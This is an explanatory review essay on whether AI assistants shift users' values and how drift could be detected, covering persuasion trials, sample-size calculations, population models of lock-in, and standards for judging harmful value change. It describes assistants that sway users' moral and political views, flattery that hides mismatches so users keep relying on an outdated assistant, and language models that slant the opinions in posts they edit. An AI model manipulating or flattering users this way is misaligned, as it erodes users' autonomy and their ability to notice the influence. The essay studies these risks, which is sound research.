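For example, a participant who rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where it leads to a worse overall outcome, and in five of the ten where it leads to a better one, has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

Right after the discussions, the group with the rule-based chatbot had a stronger rule-based inclination than the other group (d = 0.90), and the group with the outcome-based chatbot had a stronger outcome-based one (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. These figures match the paper's test statistics. The gap in rule-based inclination shrank by about two fifths, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight.

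This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change moral thinking for more than a day, and the study measured something closer to a value than an opinion on one topic is. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered particular arguments without changing how they think about new cases. About a fifth of the people recruited also did not complete all three stages.

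In a second study, of 274 people, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots affected political views. The chatbots had not discussed policy, but people whose rule-based inclination had risen were less supportive of new policies on subjects from mandatory vaccination to gun restrictions. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. The researchers estimated these indirect effects from how the inclinations and policy views varied together, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups would be.

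### A neutral thinking partner

Teng and Lyu tested what a chatbot can do when instructed to persuade, but most users talk to assistants without such instructions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) examined whether an ordinary conversation also affects values as a side effect.

The study's 200 participants, all US adults, each read three real dilemmas and wrote advice for the person facing them. In one, someone has to decide whether to take a better job in another city when their partner prefers their current city. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the model to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

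After each dilemma, participants filled in part of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is based on Schwartz's theory. It describes 57 people by what matters to them, and respondents rate how similar they are to each, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Rahman and colleagues divided the descriptions into three sets of 19 so that nobody saw the same one twice. They had already tested whether the three sets gave similar results, using another 100 people.

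They then grouped the answers into four broad values. Openness to change and self-enhancement (achievement and power) make up personal focus, while conservation and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature) make up social focus. The main score is the difference between the two, weighted by the number of portraits:

personal focus score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

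Someone who averages 4.5 on openness, 3 on self-enhancement, 4 on conservation and 5 on self-transcendence scores 3.86 − 4.5, or about −0.64. If her self-enhancement average rises to 3.7 and nothing else changes, her score rises by 0.3. If she rates every portrait higher by the same amount, her score stays the same because the increases cancel out.

Personal focus rose 0.43 points more after conversations with ChatGPT than in the reading group (0.51 standard deviations). The difference was 0.38 points for Claude (0.46 standard deviations) and 0.31 points for Gemini (0.37 standard deviations). Most of the change came from self-enhancement, and participants did not report caring much less about others.

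By the end of the third dilemma, a few minutes later, the gaps had almost vanished. The chat groups' scores had fallen back by about 0.2 to 0.27 points, and the reading group's had risen by about 0.11. With 50 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so they could have missed a small lasting shift.

It is not clear why all three models shifted people's values in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models reflect the individualism of the Western societies where much of their training text comes from. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the models' values. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think about the dilemma could explain part of the shift.

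Participants rated the AI on seven measures, including trust, likeability, intelligence and the quality of its responses. Together, these ratings explained only 7.5 percent of the variation in how much their priorities changed, which was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the ratings mostly measured whether people liked the assistant in general, and nearly everyone did. The model also gave people little reason to be suspicious, since it made no recommendation for them to accept or resist. Each person's measured change also included noise from two short questionnaires, which makes any link harder to detect. A study of 150 people cannot rule out a modest connection. Still, a developer could not have used ratings of liking and trust alone to tell whose priorities had changed.

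The effects in this study and Lyu's may have differed in persistence because the chatbots did different things. Lyu's participants heard the same kind of argument about 20 dilemmas and later judged those dilemmas again, while Rahman's had one conversation about one case and then turned to a different one. The self-persuasion exercises whose effect on benevolence lasted up to a month also targeted a value directly.

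### Trials that last a month

People use assistants for years, so researchers have begun to run longer trials. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Over the month, participants' preferences for whom to talk to shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it.

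Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments in which people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of the stranger group. The researchers conclude that using AI leads people to choose it again. However, the sample sizes they report imply that about 68 percent of the AI group and 62 percent of the stranger group had wanted an AI to begin with, so the share barely rose in the first group and fell in the second. Most of the gap seems to come from people who found that talking to a stranger was better than they had feared. They rated their human partners as much less judgmental than they had expected.

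Two other month-long studies found effects that a single session would miss. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), users' distress at being separated from the AI grew by about 1.9 percentage points a week, even though they enjoyed talking to it less and less. The distress grew faster if the AI sought a relationship with them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had AI companions while they used a generic chatbot. From the third week onwards, they responded to the chatbot more as they did to their own companions.

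None of these longer trials measured values. Wanting to confide in an AI is a preference, and a person could have it without changing their belief that friendship matters. A month-long trial with a values questionnaire would fill this gap and would not be hard to design.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial before release has to include enough people to distinguish a real shift from chance. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means that the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists, and a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect when there is none. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

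n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.68 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because *d* is squared. The last column of the table shows how much each effect would change support for a view that half the population holds, assuming opinions follow a bell curve and everyone moves by the same amount.

| Effect (*d*) | People needed in each group | Support after the shift, starting from 50% |
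|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 65.5% |
| 0.2 | 392 | 57.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 54.0% |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 50.8% |

Rahman and colleagues found an effect of about 0.4, but it would be rash to plan for one that large on that basis alone. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* cites a review for the claim that published effects in psychology are inflated and that the typical true correlation may be no larger than 0.10 (a *d* of about 0.2).

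Measuring people both before and after reduces the number of participants a trial needs. If first and second answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answers cuts that number by about half, from 1,568 in each group to roughly 800. If a fifth of the participants drop out, as in Lyu's study, the developer has to recruit a quarter more. Testing many values at once raises the risk of false alarms. A trial that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of at least one. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the main outcome in advance or by using a stricter threshold.

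Money is probably not the main obstacle. Rahman and colleagues paid about $12 an hour for a session that typically took 29 minutes, or about $5.74 per person. At that rate, recruiting the 78,400 people needed to detect an effect of 0.02 would cost about $450,000, which a leading AI company could afford, though a month of daily use would cost far more than these half-hour sessions. With an effect this small, minor flaws in the experiment also matter more than chance. If slightly more people who dislike AI drop out of the group that has to use it, this could easily produce a false effect of 0.02, and recruiting more people would not remove it.

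An experiment's findings depend on what the AI is compared with. Teng and colleagues compared their persuasive chatbot with small talk, so they could not separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about the event for five minutes. Rahman and colleagues compared a conversation with reading AI text, which isolates what the conversation adds but misses any shift the text causes. A developer who wants to know whether a new model will move people further than the current one should compare the two directly, and add a third group without AI to measure the effect of each.

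For example, a developer could test whether using a medical AI assistant leads patients to think doctors should consult an AI. It would give the assistant to a randomly chosen group of patients for a month. Before the trial, at the end and some months later, all the patients would judge an invented doctor who had worked without AI. The developer should ask whether they blame the doctor and what they think other people would say, since a norm can change through people's own judgments or through their beliefs about what others think.

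### From one user to a billion

Nearly every trial run so far would fail to detect an effect of 0.02. But in the table, an effect of that size raises support from 50 to 50.8 percent, and 0.8 percent of a billion users is eight million people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* makes a similar argument about the autocomplete experiments, warning that many people using the same biased model could shift a whole population's position on a policy. The concern is reasonable, but the figure of eight million assumes that every user gets the same exposure as the people in the trial. Shi and colleagues cite industry reports that only about 3 percent of conversations with general-purpose models are about emotional support. Conversations about moral dilemmas may be just as rare.

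The effect may also fade, as it mostly did within minutes in Rahman's study. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, found that advice from robots shifted people's choices temporarily, but they often moved back towards their first preferences when they heard other advice. A small effect that disappears before a person's next conversation will not build up over time, however many people experience it.

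If some of the effect remains, though, it can accumulate. Suppose each conversation moves a user by *s*, and a fraction *f* of her total shift remains by the next one. After many conversations, her shift levels off at:

total shift = s ÷ (1 − f)

With an *s* of 0.02, the total is 0.04 if half remains each time, 0.2 if 90 percent remains, and 2 if 99 percent remains. The last figure is far larger than anything in these experiments and probably unrealistic, because someone who already agrees with the AI has little further to move. But the calculation shows that we can learn little about years of use from a single session unless we also measure how quickly the effect fades. Some evidence that effects accumulate comes from a simpler task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that after hundreds of rounds with a biased AI, people became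 more biased in judging whether groups of faces looked sad or happy. They changed their answer in about a third of the rounds in which the AI disagreed with them.

Shifts in different people can also cancel out. In 2022, ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person, so its users could have moved in opposite directions without changing the average. An assistant that flatters its users might strengthen each user's existing view, driving people apart while the average stays the same. Researchers therefore need to compare the spread of the groups' answers as well as their averages. Rahman and colleagues did this. By the third dilemma, people in the chat groups had become more alike in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though they still disagreed about which values came first. The average had mostly returned by then, so comparing averages alone would have missed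 this change.

A shift can also spread from users to people who have never used the system, through conversation or by changing what seems normal. Trials usually test people separately, so they miss this. If users know people in the comparison group, the trial may also underestimate the effect, because the comparison group picks up some of the shift from them. Trials can measure some of this spread by randomly assigning whole communities instead of individuals, and models of whole populations can explore how far it might go.

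Comparing whole communities takes more people than comparing individuals, because members of a community resemble each other and each one adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the size of each community and ρ is the correlation between its members. For hospitals with 50 participating staff and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would take about 338 people on each side, or seven hospitals with the AI and seven without. That is feasible for a medical product that hospitals buy, but much harder for a general chatbot, because no community uses the new model before release and there are few where nobody uses an older model.

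## Can models of whole populations reveal drift before it happens?

A developer that can't run a trial on whole communities can still simulate one. In a population model, researchers write rules for how people's values respond to an assistant, to each other and to events, then calculate how those values would change over time. The calculation takes few resources and can reveal effects that build up too slowly, or across too many people, for a trial to detect. Whether the results apply to real people depends on how accurate the rules are.

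In July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed model of this kind to study how assistants that rely on old user records could hold users to their past values.

### A user, her assistant and a changing world

The model treats values as positions on numerical scales. Each user has values V, which her assistant estimates as M. The "environment" E stands for the values that would serve her best in current conditions. E moves when conditions change, for example when cheap surveillance gives people more reason to care about privacy.

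At each step, the assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

The user's values change for four reasons. She learns from experience, which moves her towards E at a rate *w*. Her friends pull her towards their average at a rate *c*. The assistant pulls her towards its estimate of her at a rate α. She also experiments, which is represented by small random changes.

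V(t+1) = V(t) + w[E(t) − V(t)] + c[friends' average − V(t)] + α[M(t) − V(t)] + random change

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant's stored picture of the user influences what she comes to value.

Suppose a single scale measures how important privacy is to a user. She is at 0.5, her friends average 0.6, and 0.8 would suit her best. The assistant's estimate is 0.4, because it dates from when she cared less. If *w* and *c* are 0.05 and α is 0.1, experience moves her up by 0.015, her friends move her up by 0.005, and the assistant moves her down by 0.01. Without the random change, she ends the step at 0.51. If α is 0.5, the assistant moves her down by 0.05 and she ends at 0.47, further from 0.8 than she started. This downward shift is a side effect, because the assistant has no influence incentive.

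### How far behind do users fall?

Suppose E moves at a constant speed *v*. After a while, V and M move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. For the average user, the random changes cancel out, and so do the friends' pulls if everyone faces the same environment, so we can leave both out.

The assistant's estimate moves at speed *v* only if λ(V − M) = v, which gives the gap between user and assistant:

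V − M = v/λ

The user moves at speed *v* only if w(E − V) − α(V − M) = v. Substituting v/λ for V − M gives her lag behind the environment:

E − V = (α + λ)v / (λw)

The table uses the model's default settings (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002). Its last column, also calculated from the equations, shows how long the average user takes to make up half the distance after a sudden change in E.

| Influence of the assistant (α) | User's lag behind the environment | Gap between user and assistant | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
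|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 80 |

The lag between users' values and current conditions grows from 20 steps to 40 and then 120, but the gap between user and assistant stays the same. A developer who tested only whether the assistant still matched its user would get the same reassuring result in all three cases. Measuring how fast users' values were changing wouldn't reveal the growing lag either, because they change at speed *v* in every case.

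A comparison with similar people who have no assistant would reveal the difference if it ran for long enough. If users start with no influence from the assistant and α then jumps to 0.5, only a quarter of the extra lag appears in the first 28 steps. A step has no set length in the model, but if it were a day, a month-long trial would miss most of the extra lag.

The sixfold figure also depends on the environment moving steadily in one direction, but in the simulations the environment usually wanders at random. If it wanders in steps of 0.002, the same equations give the average user a typical lag of about 0.006 with no influence and 0.015 when α is 0.5, which is less than two and a half times as large. (Tomašev and colleagues call the constant-drift lag a lower bound, but that holds only when the random movement is added to a steady trend.) The same increase in influence cuts the typical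 gap between user and assistant by about half, from 0.0026 to 0.0012. The test is therefore misleading in this case, because the assistant with more influence looks better matched to its user.

### Sudden shocks, flattery and slow institutions

Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with assistants, using 60 value scales. In one experiment, they suddenly shifted the environment by 0.8 and counted the steps until users' average benefit returned to 90 percent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when assistants had more influence (higher α), and much longer when influential assistants (α above 0.25) were also slow to update (λ below 0.1).

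In another run, with a shock of 1.5, users with an α of 0.5 were still badly adapted when the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. Tomašev and colleagues describe these users as trapped, but they also prove that every shock eventually fades for any positive settings. With the default settings, about 37 percent of the shock would remain after 120 steps and 2 percent after 500, so the users appear trapped partly because the simulation ended early.

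These users also kept relying on their assistants. In the model, people use an assistant less when it no longer matches their values, but they don't notice when both have fallen behind together. Flattery makes this worse by hiding part of the mismatch:

probability of use = exp[−γ(1 − s)(V − M)²]

Here γ is how strongly people react to a mismatch, and *s* is the share of the squared gap that flattery hides. An assistant with a λ of 0.01 would produce a gap of 0.2. If γ is 5, people use that assistant 82 percent of the time without flattery, and 98 percent of the time if flattery hides 90 percent of the squared gap.

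However, in the core equations, an assistant influences a user at the same rate α no matter how much she uses it, even if she abandons it. Flattery therefore affects how much she delegates to an out-of-date assistant but not what she values. This probably understates the danger of flattery, because a real person who stops using an assistant should escape at least some of its influence.

An extension of the model lets the environment respond to people, as when legislators change the law to suit public opinion. Users who change slowly then slow down their institutions, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. If institutions follow the public at a rate of 0.05, society changes at half the pace of outside conditions when α is 0, and at a seventh when α is 0.5. The users' lag behind their institutions grows only from 0.02 to 0.034, because the institutions have slowed down too. Comparing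 users with the norms around them would therefore miss most of the effect.

### Is a lag the same as lock-in?

Value lock-in is a state in which values stop responding to new experience, argument or circumstances. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term similarly, to mean a future point at which the values that control actions stop changing, according to *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of his book *What We Owe the Future*. Tomašev and colleagues present lock-in as a main risk, but their core model produces only a delay.

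One of their extensions assumes that people learn about the world partly through the assistant, which filters what they see to fit its estimate of them. With α at 0.1, the lag is 0.08 if users see everything directly, 0.18 if half of what they learn comes through the assistant, and 0.98 if nine tenths does. The gap between user and assistant is 0.02 in all three cases. The model does reach lock-in if everything users learn comes through the assistant, because they then stop learning from the environment altogether.

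Lost skills could produce lock-in more easily. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), people choose between working alone and working with AI, and their skills fade without practice. A population can then have two stable states, and once it has settled into widespread AI use, it may not return to the other. Differences between individuals weaken this tendency, but they can also split people into a highly skilled group and one that depends on AI. The model is about skills, but norms can depend on skills. If radiologists lost the ability to read scans unaided, a hospital would find it hard to revive respect for unaided judgement.

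*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes "interpretive lock-in", in which an early reading of an ambiguous concept becomes the default and people build routines on it. A model with fixed scales could miss this kind of reinterpretation, as could a ranking of Schwartz's ten values.

### Remedies that depend on an unknown

The simplest remedy that Tomašev and colleagues consider is to update the assistant faster. When α is 0.5, raising the update rate λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.24 to 0.08, but they warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

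They also propose reducing α whenever the user is far from the environment and restoring it once she has caught up. In their simulation, this works best if λ rises at the same time. Otherwise, the assistant's estimate stays where it was before the shock and pulls her back when α is restored.

Both adjustments depend on the distance between V and E, so the assistant would have to know which values would be best for its user. Tomašev and colleagues accept that developers would need a substitute measure. A developer could avoid the problem by making the assistant rely less on its stored profile at all times, since any reduction in α shrinks the lag. But the model includes no benefit from stronger personalisation to weigh against the lag, so it can't show how much personalisation is too much.

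### When the assistant carries its maker's values

In the core equations, the assistant pulls each user towards her own past values. Real assistants also reflect principles chosen by their makers, which an appendix to the paper represents as a fixed point C that attracts every assistant's estimate of its user's values. If C attracts the estimate as strongly as the user does, and λ and α are both 0.1, the user's values settle halfway between C and the values that would suit her best. They stay there even if the environment stops changing, so the gap is lasting rather than a temporary lag. In this version, comparing the user with the assistant would reveal the shift, because the assistant's estimate stays closer to C than her actual values do.

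In *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Out and Neumann (2025) proved that a single news media source that never adapts its opinion has significantly more power over a network than one that adapts. An AI developer that never revised its assistant's principles would be in much the same position.

A fixed C also reduces diversity. Suppose two groups live in different conditions, so that the best value is +1 for one and −1 for the other, and C is 0. With the settings above and no contact between the groups, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5. Social influence can also make groups more alike. If the groups influence each other at a rate of 0.05 and C has no effect, they settle at about +0.33 and −0.33. With both C and social influence, they settle at +0.25 and −0.25. A researcher who saw two communities growing more alike would therefore need to know how much contact they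 had before attributing the change to their AI assistants.

### What would connect the model to people?

None of the model's settings comes from data on people. The model also assumes that E is the right direction of change, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding on to old values might protect people if society were abandoning human rights. The members of its population never change, so it leaves out the generational replacement that Inglehart emphasised.

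The chatbot experiments do not supply the missing numbers, because they measured movement towards a position the chatbot argued for, or in a direction shared by all users, whereas α measures movement towards a user's own earlier values. To estimate α, researchers could recruit people whose circumstances had just changed, such as new immigrants, and randomly give them an assistant with a year-old profile, an assistant with a current profile, or no assistant. If those with old profiles adapted more slowly over the following months, the size of the delay would indicate α. Until someone runs such a trial, the model shows what could happen and which comparisons would fail to detect it, but it does not forecast a shift.

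### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In Tomašev's core model, each assistant learns from one person. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a single AI that learns from everybody and then advises everybody. They suggest that this loop could entrench existing beliefs until the alternatives disappear.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes a new, imperfect measurement in every round. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight *p*, and reports the result. People then combine the AI's answer with their own measurements, giving the answer a weight *q*. Their mistake is to treat it as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so the same evidence counts again each time it goes around. The loop takes over when

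(N − 1)pq > 1

With 100 people and weights of 0.1, the product is exactly 1. In simulations with a product of 0.9, beliefs converged on the true number. With a product of 1.1, repeated opinions outweighed new measurements, and the group confidently agreed on a wrong number in every run. The theorem guarantees only that the group will not settle on the exact truth, so the error could be small.

It is hard to tell which side of the threshold real AI use is on. With a billion users, even tiny weights would seem to exceed it, unless they shrink as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues recognise that trust in each individual tends to shrink in this way. If the AI takes a plain average, for example, *p* is 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes q > 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. To test the model, researchers would have to measure how much a new version of a chatbot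 learns from its users' opinions and how much those users discount its answers. They would also have to adapt the model, because many questions about values may have no correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions on topics such as whether population decline is good for young people, and they repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that could see all their opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. The researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority and supplied no new evidence from outside, so the simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement under favourable conditions, but not how often it would among people.

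### Did chatbot users' ideas become less diverse?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and scored the distance between pairs of concepts from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). In a tree of a million concepts, for example, a score of 0.5 means that pairs typically fall within the same cluster of 1,000. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

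Overall, diversity on these subjects fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. The evidence was stronger for a change when the site switched to a new model version. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six analyses pointed to a loss of diversity after switches, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

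Ordinary trends in the population rarely change direction on the day of a software update, so the updates may well have had some effect. But a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human data. It might refuse more political questions, for instance, and users would then stop asking them. Users' messages also concern what they need that day, which may have little to do with what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

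They call for randomised trials, which AI companies could run on their own users. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test the loop, a company could train one version of a model on recent user feedback and another on older feedback, assign users to them at random, and survey those users' values several times. Diversity would be useful to measure but not enough on its own, because in Tomašev's model with a steady trend, everyone can fall equally far behind without becoming more alike.

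### Can language models stand in for people?

Simulations with language-model agents look more realistic than models built from equations, since the agents can argue, remember and change their minds in ordinary language. A developer could create thousands of them and watch how their values change as they interact with a new assistant. This would be informative only if the agents started with the values of the people they represent.

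In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested this with 1,238 agents based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. The agents, played by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B, held 3,895 conversations about subjects such as unemployment benefits and AI in recruitment. Another model judged which values they expressed. By the stricter of two standards, only 32 to 45 percent of the agents expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. After that, 2 to 6 percent drifted.

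The simulated population still ended up far from the real one. About 20 percent of the agents were assigned moderate values on both of the survey's main dimensions, but only 7 to 13 percent had them at the end. The share with traditional values and a strong concern for survival rose from 10 percent to between 18 and 39 percent, depending on the model. A developer who compared the assigned values with the final ones would see a large shift towards traditional values, but most of it came from the models failing to play their assigned roles.

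Stronger models may do better, and simpler instructions can help. In a smaller test with 82 agents, removing details such as age and religion raised GPT-4o's success rate from 44 to 71 percent. But an agent needs those details to represent a particular group. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reflects a wider concern about such studies. One audit would be to run the same agents without the new assistant and to repeat the simulation with a different underlying model. If the shift appeared even without the assistant, or with only one of the models, the assistant would probably not be the cause. A simulation that passed would still need to be checked against people, for instance by using it to predict the results of a month-long trial before the trial began.

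### Matching known patterns and measuring inputs

Researchers can also judge a model by whether it reproduces patterns seen in history. *Modelling Value Change* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2024) simulates a society that uses technologies that cause moral problems. The society's values help it notice these problems, and it can respond by changing its values, temporarily or permanently, or by inventing better technology. Across 7,168 runs, the model produced both sudden moral revolutions and lock-in, which here means the continued use of a technology that society has come to find unacceptable. Problems were worst in societies that resisted change and faced large shocks.

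This supports the theory behind the model a little, since the theory would be poor if it could not produce a moral revolution. But many different rules could produce the same patterns, and de Wildt and van de Poel say they did not test whether theirs match real societies. That test would need long records of technologies, moral complaints and values in several countries, and the model would have to fit countries that were not used to build it.

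A population model comes closer to forecasting when researchers measure some of its inputs. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning, but the models tended to shift the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The researchers then simulated how the shifts they had measured for one model, Gemma 3, would spread through a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users.

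In this model, people combine their original opinion with the opinions they see in others' posts, some of which AI has edited. Readers absorb the slant and pass it on in posts that the AI edits again. In some simulations, the average opinion eventually moved 8.9 times as far as a single round of editing would have moved it. For a simple case in which everybody uses the AI, Tsirtsis and colleagues derived the amplification exactly:

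amplification = (1 − h) / [h + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

Here *h* is the weight people give to their original opinion, and *m* is the fraction of a post's distance from the AI's neutral point that remains after the edit. If *m* is 0.9, the amplification is 1.9 when *h* is 0.3 and 4.7 when *h* is 0.1. The forecast therefore depends heavily on *h*, and the researchers assumed its value. They note that earlier studies have tested the underlying theory of social influence on people, but its use with AI editing is new.

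The model deals with opinions on single issues, and it assumes that people never lose their attachment to their original opinion, which rules out lock-in. A developer could still measure a new AI model's edits before release and use them to forecast which way opinion would move if many people adopted it. To test the forecast, a platform could introduce the editing tool in a random subset of communities and survey all the communities before and after. LinkedIn offers another test because it discontinued its AI-improved posts feature after more than two years. If the opinion model is right, any shift that the feature caused should now be fading.

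## Which value shifts should count as harm?

People's values change all the time, and some of the changes are moral learning. A warning system that reported every shift would therefore be of little use, so someone has to decide which shifts deserve a warning.

Maya and Ruth are hypothetical users of an AI assistant. Maya spends many evenings asking it about farming. Over several months she becomes much more concerned about animals and stops eating meat. Ruth first lets the assistant choose her meals, then answer her friends, and eventually decide whether she should change jobs. She used to think it important to make such decisions herself, but now she doesn't mind leaving them to the assistant. Both women are happy with how they have changed. Most people would probably worry more about Ruth, and a good standard should either justify that worry or give us a reason to drop it.

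### Present values

On the simplest standard, a shift is harmful if it moves people away from the values they held before they used the system. A developer can record those values before the AI has had a chance to influence them. By this standard the assistant has harmed Ruth, but it has also harmed Maya if she cared little about animals to begin with.

Much moral progress would have counted as harm under the same standard. A slaveholding society would have had to count abolition as harm, as would a Dutch official in 1960 judging the growing acceptance of homosexuality. People's present values may also be a product of injustice. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, how readily they obey and how far they stand up for themselves. An assistant that protected such values might reinforce someone's habit of giving way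 to others.

A defender could reply that only people's deeper values count. Perhaps Maya always thought needless suffering was bad, and simply learned how farms treat pigs. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025), a paper on personalised AI advisers, treats a change as authentic when someone discovers or sharpens a commitment she already had. This seems right about Maya, but it greatly weakens the standard, because almost any shift follows from some value if that value is abstract enough. Ruth, for example, could say that her shift follows from the value she has always placed on peace of mind.

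Sharma and colleagues use a standard of this kind, counting a value judgement as distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. They do not consider it harmful in itself to defer to an AI or to lose a skill, such as navigating by the stars once one has GPS. By this standard, Ruth would be fine as long as the assistant's decisions reflected what she cared about. But she also cared about making the decisions herself, and it is unclear how the standard applies when a person has given up the value at issue.

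### Later values

Another option is to ask people afterwards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed this for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. They consider a nudge acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". This test works well when people already know what they want, or want help with self-control. But Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, points out that people would sometimes be content with the results of several different nudges, and that a nudge sometimes creates the preferences they judge it by. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem with life-changing experiences, where people might be happy whichever way they chose.

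*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives an extreme example. A man is firmly opposed to adopting a child, so his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on him until he agrees. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of the manipulation when he learns of it. A test based on later approval would allow this manipulation because it produced his approval.

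Maya and Ruth would both pass too. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for humanlike AI, says that a user who has gradually outsourced her judgement may be entirely satisfied, so her consent is not evidence of autonomy. Ruth is in almost exactly this position. Asking her whether she *wants* to have her new values would not help much either because, as Pettigrew notes, these second-order preferences often change along with the first-order ones.

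Later regret is still worth looking for, because it is a good reason for a warning. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of harm, such as users who had sent a message the AI wrote and then said "it wasn't me". They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270. They found no conversation in which a user had visibly adopted a distorted value judgement, but they warn that this does not mean there were none. A user whose values had changed completely would feel no regret, so the absence of regret is weak evidence that no harm occurred.

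### A compromise between selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions, but on behalf of the whole group. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he says he wrote his book on the subject after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. Future selves count because they have to live with the decision. Past selves may count if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. The value of an outcome *o* is then a weighted sum of how much each self values it:

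U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

The weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose Ruth's present self rates making her own decisions at 8 and delegating them at 3, while her later self would rate them at 4 and 10. If only these two selves count, she should keep making her own decisions if her present self has a weight above about 0.55. If the assistant could make her later self rate delegation at 20, the threshold would rise to about 0.76. A system could therefore pass this test by creating stronger desires, unless the weights depend on how the later self came about.

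Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights, but he suggests giving more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one. Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests this on two characters. Fernando, who comes from Pettigrew's book, wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving closer selves more weight favours the charity. Burri's Fernanda prefers the portraits now and will prefer the charity later, so the same rule favours the portraits, which seems wrong. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give more weight to morally better values. That might favour Maya's later self, but only if we already know that her later values are better.

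Closeness is also a poor guide when change is gradual. Ruth changes very little from one month to the next, so each month's Ruth would give the next month's a lot of weight, even though the last Ruth is nothing like the first.

### Experiences that nobody can assess in advance

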